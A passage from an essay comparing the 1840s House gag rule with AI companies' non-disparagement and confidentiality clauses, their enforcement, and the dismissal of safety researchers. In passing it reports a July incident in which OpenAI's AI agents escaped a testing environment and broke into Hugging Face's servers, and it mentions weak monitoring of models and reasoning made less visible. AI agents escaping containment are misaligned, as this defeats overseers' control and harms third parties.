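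Some of the pressure on those northern Democrats came from the Liberty Party, which abolitionists founded in 1840. It ran candidates in 37 races for the House elected in 1840–41 and in 120 races for the next one. It rarely won more than 5% of the vote, but in 15 northern districts its vote was larger than the gap between the Whig and the Democrat, so Democrats in close races had reason to worry about abolitionist voters.

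New northern Democrats faced somewhat more of this pressure than veterans did. About 56% of the new members had a Liberty Party opponent, compared with 43% of the veterans, and their districts had an average of 3.1 antislavery chapters, compared with 2.4. These differences are in the expected direction but modest. Jenkins and Stewart tried to explain statistically why individual members changed their votes, but found too few changes to analyse.

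Electoral pressure explains the repeal better than the number of petitions alone. Petitions were arriving in large numbers around 1838, yet the House made the rule stricter and repealed it only when petitions were near their lowest. The petition drives may have mattered mainly because they built the local organisations that later ran candidates and threatened incumbents' seats.

Party control alone does not explain the gag rule's repeal well. The Whigs, who mostly opposed the rule, failed to remove it when they held the House from 1841 to 1843. The Democrats then gained about fifty seats, and the House repealed the rule under a Democratic majority.

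Party discipline is a better explanation than party strength. Van Buren had supported the gag to keep northern and southern Democrats together, and it lasted while southern leaders insisted on northern votes. In December 1843 Wise, who had fought Adams for years, announced that he would stop resisting. Historians have suggested that he wanted a diplomatic post in Brazil and needed northern senators to confirm him. Jenkins and Stewart think it more likely that southern leaders could see that the rule was hurting their northern allies in elections. This account is compatible with the electoral explanation because it describes how electoral pressure in the North might have influenced southerners.

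The other main rival explanation for the repeal is the dispute over Texas. In April 1844 President John Tyler's government signed a treaty to annex Texas, where slavery was legal. Van Buren opposed immediate annexation, and in May southern delegates helped deny him the Democratic nomination for president, which went to Polk. On this account, Van Buren's northern supporters voted for repeal in December partly to retaliate against the southerners.

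The timing of the votes is evidence against Texas as the main cause. Northern Democrats had already voted 56 to 32 against the gag in February, before the treaty and the convention. In December they voted 55 to 29 against it, so the share opposed rose only from about 64% to 65%. Most of them had therefore turned against the rule before the quarrel over the nomination.

Democrats' resentment over Texas could still have helped end the gag rule. The old rules had survived by a single vote in February, so a few resentful Democrats would have been enough to change the result. But that resentment does not explain why the February vote was so close.

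### What repeal left in place

The members who ended the gag had not become abolitionists. On 26 February 1844, the day before it refused to put the gag into the new rules, the House voted 151 to 2 that Congress had no power to interfere with the states' "domestic institutions", a phrase that included slavery, according to Voteview's *28th Congress > House > Vote 123*. The northerners in that majority objected to the gag because it limited their constituents' right to petition.

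The same Congress later approved the annexation of Texas. ProQuest's *28th Congress* explains that members took Polk's victory in the presidential election to mean that voters favoured annexation. Tyler signed the resolution on 1 March 1845, less than three months after the House had restored the right to present antislavery petitions.

Repeal let members present the petitions again, but it did not oblige the House to act on them. A committee could still ignore a petition, as committees had done with unwelcome papers before 1836. Congress banned the slave trade in the District of Columbia in 1850 but left slavery legal there.

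It is hard to argue that the gag kept slavery alive in the District of Columbia. Any bill to abolish it there needed the Senate's agreement, and few senators wanted abolition there in 1836. Slavery in the District lasted eight years under the gag and more than seventeen years after it. Nothing in the votes of the 1840s suggests that the gag had held back a majority for abolition there.

The gag rule was worded neutrally, but its burden fell almost entirely on abolitionists. They made up for some of what they lost by making the rule itself a political issue. They could do this because the rule was public and citizens were still free to organise and vote against the representatives who had passed it.

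Congress abolished slavery in the District in April 1862, a year into the Civil War, after most of the southern members had left.

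## What the AI companies' clauses say

The House adopted its gag rule in public, so anyone could read it. OpenAI's exit agreement became public only because people passed copies to Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, who described it on 17 May 2024 and published several of the documents the following week.

### How a "general release" became a promise of silence

OpenAI paid many of its staff partly in units, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's profits. By Piper's account, many employees earned more from units than from salary. They signed the paperwork for the units when they joined, and one line in it required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given that line much thought.

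They had little reason to. An engineer who read the line carefully in 2021 could reasonably have expected to promise not to sue over an unpaid bonus when she left, but nothing in the phrase suggested that she would also have to promise never to call the company reckless.

OpenAI (2024) repeated the condition in its letter to departing staff, telling anyone with vested units that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The document that came with the letter was headed "General Release", and most of it did release claims. But it also contained a confidentiality clause with no end date and promises not to disparage the company, to keep the agreement's own terms secret, and not to interfere with the company's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors.

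The employee had therefore agreed to sign a document years before she saw it, and OpenAI decided what it contained. Some people who discussed the leaked papers online argued that she could have submitted a plain release drafted by her own lawyer, since the grant required nothing more. They may have been right, but if they were wrong, she could have lost her units.

The Privy Council similarly held Bishop Davenant to a wider rule than the one Charles I had printed. Davenant could cite the printed text, but an OpenAI employee could cite only the words "general release", and the company had written its own interpretation of them.

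### What the employee promised

In exchange for signing the release, the employee kept the units she had already earned and was offered no other payment. By signing, she also declared that she was doing so voluntarily and without duress.

She gave up all her claims against OpenAI, including ones she did not yet know about, but OpenAI gave up no claims against her. These included claims for unpaid bonuses, wrongful termination, retaliation and whistleblowing. She could still give information to a government agency and take part in its investigations, but she gave up any money the agency might win for her.

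The non-disparagement clause barred her from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, with no exception for true statements. It also protected the company's officers, directors, supervisors, employees and equity holders, so a complaint about one manager could have breached it. The clause had no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for life.

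Like any non-disparagement clause, this one was not viewpoint-neutral. It was also not mutual, because OpenAI made no promise about what it would say about her.

The clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so an engineer might argue that she had spoken to protect the public, not to hurt the company. But a believable warning about a company's safety tests will nearly always harm its reputation, whatever the speaker intended. By speaking, she would have risked her units on someone else's reading of "calculated".

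A separate paragraph required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could tell only her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children. The list left out siblings, friends, future employers and journalists. If her father repeated the terms to a neighbour, she was liable.

Piper reported that a signer could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. The wording of this version is slightly narrower, since it makes only the terms and the amount of money confidential. A signer could perhaps have said that she had signed a release, but not that it stopped her criticising the company, because that was one of its terms.

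The secrecy paragraph was neutral between viewpoints, because it forbade the employee to call the exit terms either generous or harsh. It was still one-sided, because it bound only the employee and left OpenAI free to describe the terms however it liked.

### The confidentiality clause

The release defined "proprietary information" broadly. Its examples included trade secrets, computer programs and data, which most companies protect, but also policies, staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". The employee could never disclose any of this without written consent from the chief operating officer. The confidentiality agreement she had signed when she was hired also stayed in force.

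This promise is the most even-handed in the document as worded, but the consent provision makes it less so in practice. Suppose two former engineers each want to publish an account of how OpenAI tested a model, one admiring and one alarmed. Both need permission from the same executive, who may approve the first and refuse the second without giving a reason, so the public could end up seeing only the admiring account. Charles I kept a similar power when he let the clergy debate doctrine only under a licence from him.

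### What a breach could cost

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units the employee had kept by signing and recover damages and legal fees. It could also seek an order to stop her speaking. She could therefore lose her units by refusing to sign, or by signing and then speaking in breach of the agreement at any time in her life.

Most disputes would have gone to a private arbitrator in San Francisco rather than a judge or jury. The two sides would have split the arbitrator's costs equally, and the loser would normally have paid the winner's lawyers. These terms are mutual, but they would have worried a researcher with one large asset much more than a company then valued at about $80 billion.

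### Control over the units

The 60-day deadline was the longest anyone had. In two cases Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to go through them, and a company representative replied that the employee had to sign the release within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most people signed, according to Piper's reporting as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he might not be able to sell them.

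That threat was nearly as serious, because OpenAI's units do not trade on a stock exchange. Staff could sell them only at tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organised. Someone shut out of every sale would still own units worth millions of dollars on paper, but might never be able to turn them into cash.

The founding documents of the holding company that managed the units repeated the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could take part in a sale. So an employee who signed the release and kept every promise in it still depended on OpenAI's goodwill to sell her units.

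Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, which Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes as a sign that he did know. His signature is decent evidence but not conclusive, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. His claim that OpenAI never took anyone's units is easier to accept, but it matters less than it seems to, because a company rarely needs to carry out a threat when nearly everyone signs.

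### What OpenAI withdrew in May 2024

After the reports, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from their promises not to disparage it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, which implies that some remained bound.

The exception for mutual clauses is odd if they are fairer than one-sided ones. From May 2024, a former engineer who had signed OpenAI's standard, one-sided clause could criticise the company freely, but one who had negotiated a mutual clause could not.

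OpenAI presumably kept the mutual clauses because it was still bound by them and wanted the other party's silence in return. That is reasonable as a bargain between the two, but the public gains nothing from OpenAI's silence about one engineer and might learn a good deal from that engineer's opinion of OpenAI.

OpenAI kept its confidentiality terms, which are now the main contractual limit on what its staff can tell outsiders. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information, while the employees say it punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

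### Anthropic's severance agreements

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A few weeks after the OpenAI reports, a participant in an online discussion asserted, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to say anything bad about the company or tell anyone about the promise.

Several current and former employees replied that they had signed no such clause. Another participant pointed out that current staff at OpenAI would not have known about its clause either, because the company showed it to employees only when they left. The replies were therefore weaker evidence than they first appeared.

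Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into its severance agreements, and into some employment contracts outside the United States. McCandlish said that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, that anyone who had signed them was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

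These terms seem to have been worded about as one-sidedly as OpenAI's. But McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, so someone who turned down the severance pay kept everything she had already earned.

A company that dismisses someone for good reasons can make a fair case for paying her not to say publicly that the dismissal was unjust, since she can decide whether the money is worth more to her than the complaint. But that case supports only a narrow clause about the dismissal. It does not justify a promise that would stop her, years later, from criticising a product launched after she left, nor does it justify hiding the promise.

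Anthropic assured people who had already signed that they could speak about safety, but the statement did not clearly free them to criticise anything else. This is an improvement for safety critics, though the boundary is uncertain. For example, a former employee who thought the company lobbied too hard against a new law would have had to guess whether her complaint counted as a safety concern.

### Google DeepMind's contracts in Britain

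The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff at Google DeepMind in Britain were pressing Google to remove clauses that banned them for life from publicly criticising the company. Many had signed the clause as a condition of employment (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). The newspaper examined one contract and interviewed two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which summarises the report. Google has not disclosed how many people the clause binds.

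The dispute began after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October over Google's military and surveillance contracts. She told the BBC that she was in principle barred for life from criticising Google and had decided to ignore the restriction. Colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

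Nobody has reported that these contracts put vested shares at risk. Liguori feared a lawsuit. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that being sued by Google was "different".

A promise made on joining looks fairer than one made on leaving, because an applicant who dislikes the terms can take another job without losing anything she has earned. But she also knows much less about what she is promising not to discuss. Liguori joined in May 2023 to work on AI and, by her account, did not yet know about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israel. The contract later became one of her main reasons for leaving.

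A company can also change its policy after an employee has signed. When Liguori joined Google, its published AI principles still ruled out uses in weapons and surveillance. Google dropped those commitments in 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. An employee who objected was defending the policy in force when she signed her contract. On this issue, the clause protected the incumbent management while it changed the status quo. Charles I's ban did much the same in the English Church, according to Tyacke.

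The wording is one-sided in the same way as OpenAI's, and no published account mentions a matching promise by the company. Press reports sometimes call the clause an NDA. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, describes it as a ban both on criticising Google and on sharing what staff know about the dangers of AI. These are separate restrictions, and deleting the non-disparagement clause would leave any duty of confidentiality in place.

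A Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the clause against people who have left. A spokesperson told the Post that new contracts no longer apply the ban after employment ends. According to The A.V. Club, the company has not rewritten the old ones.

A researcher hired in 2023 has therefore promised in writing to stay silent for life, and has an executive's word that Google will not enforce that promise. One hired under the new contract has made no such promise about the time after she leaves. Both apparently still have to avoid criticising Google in public while they work there. The employees who object want the old contracts changed as well, which is reasonable because a later executive could decide to enforce a clause that is still in them. Google says staff can raise safety concerns through internal channels, but those channels do not reach the public.

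### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Meta has used non-disparagement terms in at least one severance agreement that became public. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed it in 2017, and in March 2025 an arbitrator relied on it to order her to stop promoting a critical memoir. The agreement predates the current AI boom, so it doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers sign today.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its US separation agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, sexual assault or a breach of wage law. A worry that a model is unsafe does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

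A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report wrongdoing and promises not to punish them for it. Such a policy can soften a strict contract, but outsiders can judge it only if the company publishes it. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven AI developers in its *AI Safety Index*. The index found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it did so after the press exposed its exit terms. The other six developers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The index did not grade Microsoft.

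The table sets out the clauses whose terms are best known.

| Company and clause | What it forbids | Penalty | Wording | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, non-disparagement | Criticism of the company or its people, with no end date | Loss of vested units, damages, legal fees | One-sided: restricts only criticism and only the employee | Dropped from standard exit papers in May 2024; mutual versions excepted from the release |
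| OpenAI, secrecy of the exit terms | Revealing the terms, except to advisers and close family | The same | Viewpoint-neutral, but binds only the employee | OpenAI says it will not cancel vested units |
| OpenAI, confidentiality | Disclosing internal information without consent | The same under the 2024 release | Viewpoint-neutral, but the company controls consent | Not part of the 2024 withdrawal |
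| Anthropic, non-disparagement in severance agreements | Criticism of the company | Never tied to vested equity, according to the company | One-sided | Removal from standard agreements began in June 2024; not enforced against safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind (Britain), non-disparagement | Public criticism of Google, for life | Staff fear lawsuits; no loss of shares reported | One-sided | New contracts end the ban when the job ends; old ones unchanged, but Google says it does not enforce them against leavers |

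## How the clauses deter: enforcement and the fear of it

OpenAI says it never took back anyone's vested equity, yet most departing staff signed its exit agreement. A penalty can therefore silence people even if the company never imposes it. Companies sometimes dismiss or sue people for speaking, but perhaps more often people keep quiet because they expect a penalty that might never come. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is much harder to measure than dismissals and lawsuits because nobody records the warnings an engineer decided not to give.

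### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, traces the case to a September article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The model's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and searched for the source.

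OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of the chats were set to delete messages after a certain time. OpenAI also had other reasons to worry about security. Weeks earlier, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

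OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group.

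The researchers deny sharing confidential information, and each describes a different reason for dismissal. Korbak was the technical contact for an outside investigation by Redwood and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They were investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak says it was his job to talk to METR. He says someone at OpenAI told him he was being dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

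Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter the three published on 8 October, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

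The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. OpenAI does not deny that contact with outside researchers was part of the case, and the researchers do not deny the contact. They disagree about whether the contact broke the rules and whether it was the real reason. The complaint about the inbox is separate because it does not depend on what anyone told an outsider.

Several kinds of evidence could help to decide between them.

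| Evidence | What would support OpenAI | What would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Greenblatt and METR | Design details that nobody had cleared for sharing | Only material that was cleared or already public |
| Korbak's instructions for the METR investigation | Limits that he ignored | Permission for what he sent |
| Email logs and requests to the IT department | Wang opened the inbox after she stopped needing it | She asked IT to remove her access and left the inbox alone |
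| The investigation file | Suspicion began with evidence about the leak | Suspicion began with complaints about their views |
| Earlier cases | OpenAI dismissed other people for similar breaches | OpenAI overlooked similar breaches by people who were not critics |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. The disappearing messages may be permanently lost. Using that Signal setting is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use it for ordinary privacy. The researchers may breach their duty of confidentiality if they publish documents in their own defence, while the company can release whatever it likes from its own files. Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing.

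In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked OpenAI for specifics: what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They gave the company until 13 November to reply (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Proof that an employee broke a rule would not establish why the company dismissed them. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic may wait until the critic breaks a rule that everyone breaks. The breach would be real, but the company would not have dismissed a more agreeable employee for it.

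### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner was on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He said such discussions were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this, as the blogger thezvi relates in *OpenAI #8*. He had also written a memo criticising the company's security, which reached members of its board. He said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than just warning him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

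Office politics is a third possible explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. A manager might have wanted Aschenbrenner gone because of the document, the memo or the alliance, and the dismissal alone doesn't show which.

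### How a neutral rule allows selective enforcement

Nearly everyone breaks a confidentiality rule that covers nearly everything at work. OpenAI's 2024 release listed policies, staffing and practices among the things a former employee could never disclose. Under a rule that broad, an engineer is in breach if she tells a friend at another laboratory that her team is about to hire ten people, or that the next model is astonishing. Managers cannot punish everyone, so they must choose whom to punish, and the rule's neutral wording does not limit that choice. They can also approve a flattering leak afterwards, just as OpenAI's consent provision let an executive allow an admiring account and refuse an alarmed one.

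Enforcement can fall mainly on critics even if investigators try to be fair. When details of a controversial design reach the press, the obvious suspects are the people who objected to it. The three researchers at OpenAI had argued inside the company for keeping AI reasoning visible, so a fair investigator might well have started with them.

Suppose a company has 100 critics and 900 other staff, and 10% of each group have broken the confidentiality rule. Investigators check the phones of 50 critics and 90 of the others, and the company dismisses every offender they find. On average, it dismisses 5 of the 100 critics and 9 of the 900 others. The critics are five times as likely to lose their jobs, although both groups broke the rule at the same rate and every offender caught received the same punishment.

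A list of dismissed safety researchers is therefore not enough to show bias, just as a list of punished Calvinists was not enough under Charles I. The best evidence would be leaks that favoured the company and went unpunished even though management knew about them. These would have to match the punished leaks in the sensitivity of the information, the rank of the person leaking it and the kind of recipient. If one engineer kept her job after telling an outside researcher about a secret design she admired, and another lost hers after describing the same design with alarm, it would be hard to call the enforcement neutral.

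The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer would be useful, but to make a comparison they would also need to know which leaks OpenAI had noticed and not punished.

Aschenbrenner's case comes somewhat close to such a comparison. He said the confidential item OpenAI pointed to was a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work as well as people, by 2027 or 2028. The company had already announced publicly that it aimed to solve the main problems of controlling such systems by mid-2027. If his description is right, the line revealed little. Because the earlier disclosure was an official announcement rather than a leak, the example bears more on how serious the breach was than on whether OpenAI let other people's leaks pass.

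A company could defend punishing some leaks more severely than others, because a leaked design may help a competitor or a foreign government, while a leaked compliment usually harms nobody. This is compatible with neutrality as long as the danger comes from the technical details. If the only harm is that the public thinks less of the company, the confidentiality rule is working as a non-disparagement clause.

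### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta has shown that a large technology company will enforce a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Within days, an arbitrator issued an emergency order requiring her to stop promoting the book and to make no further disparaging remarks.

The order was based on her 2017 severance agreement and did not decide whether the book was true. Meta said publicly that the book was false and defamatory, which the agreement allowed, but the author could not give interviews to defend it.

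The arbitrator had no power over Wynn-Williams's publisher, which had signed nothing with Meta, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. In April 2025 she testified before a US Senate subcommittee. In September 2025 the British politician Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta confirmed that her agreement set that figure for each material violation, but she had reportedly not had to pay anything by then.

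At $50,000 each, twenty interviews could cost her $1 million. Enforcement failed to suppress the book and probably helped it sell. It may have worked better as a warning, because engineers at other companies who read about the case would learn that an employer had enforced a promise nearly eight years old. Few of them could count on income from a bestseller to help pay their lawyers.

### Why a small risk can be enough

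Suppose a former employee is in roughly Kokotajlo's position. She owns shares worth $2 million, which make up 85% of her family's wealth, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will take them if she criticises it.

Her average loss from speaking is 2% of $2 million, or $40,000. But most people would find losing nearly everything much worse than that average suggests. One common way to allow for this is to assume that each halving of her wealth would hurt her equally. On that assumption, the risk is as bad for her as a certain loss of:

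$2.35 million × (1 − 0.15^0.02) ≈ $88,000

Here $2.35 million is her total wealth, 0.15 is the fraction of it she would keep if the company took her shares, and 0.02 is the chance that it would. The true cost might be higher or lower, since people differ in how much they fear a large loss.

She would bear all of this cost herself, while the public would get most of the benefit from her warning, so she might keep quiet even if the warning were worth millions of dollars to other people. A company that wants her to stay silent can achieve this just by leaving her unsure what it would do if she spoke.

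### Contracts that no court would enforce

Evidence from ordinary workers suggests that people obey contracts even when a court would not enforce them. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara studied noncompete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor after leaving a job. A few American states, including California, refuse to enforce these clauses against ordinary employees, but employers there use them anyway.

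Starr, Prescott and Bishara used a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers and job seekers to compare people who had signed noncompetes with people who had not. Whether or not their state enforced the clauses, workers with noncompetes were less likely to leave their jobs, and those who did leave were less likely to go to a competitor.

In the same survey, workers with noncompetes seemed to look for jobs and receive offers about as often as other workers, but many said the clause was an important reason for turning down a competitor, even where it was unenforceable. Their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit predicted their choices.

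In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that about 70% of workers with unenforceable noncompetes thought the clauses were enforceable. Telling some of these workers the truth changed their beliefs and what they said they would do, but the clauses still affected their decisions about new jobs. Some may have felt bound by their word or feared for their reputations.

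The main study was observational, and employers may ask for noncompetes mostly in jobs that people would be slow to leave anyway. The workers' own explanations make it more likely that the clauses had some effect, but don't show how large it was.

AI researchers can afford lawyers, and many of them work in California, where moving between rival laboratories is common, so they are probably less likely than these workers to misunderstand noncompetes. Mistaken beliefs about the law should therefore explain less of their behaviour. But their fear may be better founded, because a company can often enforce at least part of a non-disparagement or confidentiality clause.

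A worker who ignores a noncompete usually gets a better job, while an AI researcher who criticises a former employer normally gets nothing for it and may lose a friend or a reference. If a void noncompete can stop people from accepting higher pay, a clause that might be valid could easily stop researchers from speaking out.

### Employer reviews after states limited secrecy

Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied speech more directly in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022). California, Illinois and New Jersey had passed laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. The economists examined reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously.

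They compared the change in reviews in those three states with the change elsewhere. For example, if average ratings fell by 0.10 stars in a state with a new law and by 0.02 stars in other states over the same period, they would attribute the extra 0.08 to the law. The comparison removes the effects of nationwide changes, such as a recession, but it can mislead if something else affected reviews in the three states at the same time.

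After the laws took effect, workers in the three states posted more negative information about their employers than expected from the comparison, and they hid less about themselves. The agreements had apparently deterred workers from complaining even on a website where they could post anonymously.

This is better evidence about AI companies' confidentiality clauses than the noncompete study, because it measures what people said after the limits on their speech were loosened. But it concerns harassment, which is unlawful and which many workers can recognise. A company that tests a model too briefly may break no law, and the state laws would not clearly have freed anyone to reveal it.

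Anonymity also protects AI researchers less than it protects Glassdoor reviewers. A shop assistant who writes that managers ignore complaints could be any of thousands of people, but if an AI researcher writes that a particular model failed a particular test, perhaps six people could have written it. The small size of the field probably makes researchers more cautious, even though their skills would help them find another job.

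### What AI company staff have said

The evidence from AI companies is less systematic. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their open letter, which VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Current staff have several reasons to stay anonymous, so this does not show that they feared the confidentiality clause in particular.

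The three dismissed researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about their case had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Wang thought the lesson for anyone still there was that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". All three have an interest in saying this, and they were describing other people's fears. But the effect is plausible even if OpenAI dismissed them for good reasons. Colleagues who do not know what the offence was cannot tell which conversations are safe, so a careful employee might avoid outside researchers altogether.

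OpenAI responded in an internal memo that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Such a statement reassures staff only if they can check it against actual cases, and the company has not disclosed the details of this case.

At Google DeepMind in Britain, dozens of employees joined a discussion group about their lifelong non-disparagement clause. According to Wilkins, one told the Washington Post that even if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The employee was guessing at Google's motive, but presumably knew more about how it felt to be bound by the clause.

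Staff also face pressure that does not come from contracts. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, which he connected with the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at technology companies in which staff speak out about a neglected safety team and management then disbands it in a reorganisation. Managers could still do this if every non-disparagement clause were deleted.

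AI staff do speak out, however. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Signing was probably safer than most criticism, because so many people signed together, they asked for a policy without revealing secrets, and some executives also favoured a slowdown. Still, the letter suggests that the clauses suppress inside information more than general opinions.

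Employees also raise warnings inside companies. According to the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of an earlier reply to Congress. Fear did not stop the two employees from telling executives, but Congress and the public also needed the information.

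An anonymous survey could measure the fear more directly. It would need separate questions about contracts, careers and loyalty to colleagues, because a researcher may keep quiet for any of these reasons. It would also need to protect people who do not trust the promise of anonymity.

One established method is to give half the staff a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a fifth, such as "I have kept a safety concern from outsiders because of my contract". Each person reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% of staff have withheld a concern for that reason, though no individual has had to admit it. Even with 200 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a survey of one small safety team would reveal almost nothing.

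### Whether an unenforced clause does harm

A company may reply that a clause it has never enforced cannot have hurt anyone. OpenAI and Google have both given critics similar answers.

Suppose 20 former employees would criticise a company if they were free to. The company will punish nobody if the clause frightens all 20 into silence, or if they all speak and it ignores them. Its enforcement record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the clause did any harm. It would be more useful to know what people said after the company released them from the clause.

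In May 2024, OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote that he had signed his only to avoid losing his vested equity. Within two weeks of the release, he signed the open letter criticising AI companies' secrecy. The threat to his equity had evidently affected him, although OpenAI never carried it out. A single case cannot show how many others the threat affected, and the news coverage that month may have encouraged people to speak whether or not they had signed an agreement.

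The company's reply would be correct if everyone bound by the clause knew that it was no longer enforced and trusted the company not to enforce it later. An executive's spoken assurance is not enough for that, especially for someone who has read about Wynn-Williams. A signed waiver would come much closer. If Google gave one to everybody who had accepted the old British contract, and none of them then said anything new, that would be decent evidence that the clause had been harmless.

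## Reasons for confidentiality and the disclosures the law protects

Google could waive its old British non-disparagement clauses without losing much, because its confidentiality clauses would still apply. Waiving the confidentiality clauses too would harm it a great deal, because AI companies have valuable secrets, some of which are also dangerous.

### What an AI company needs to keep secret

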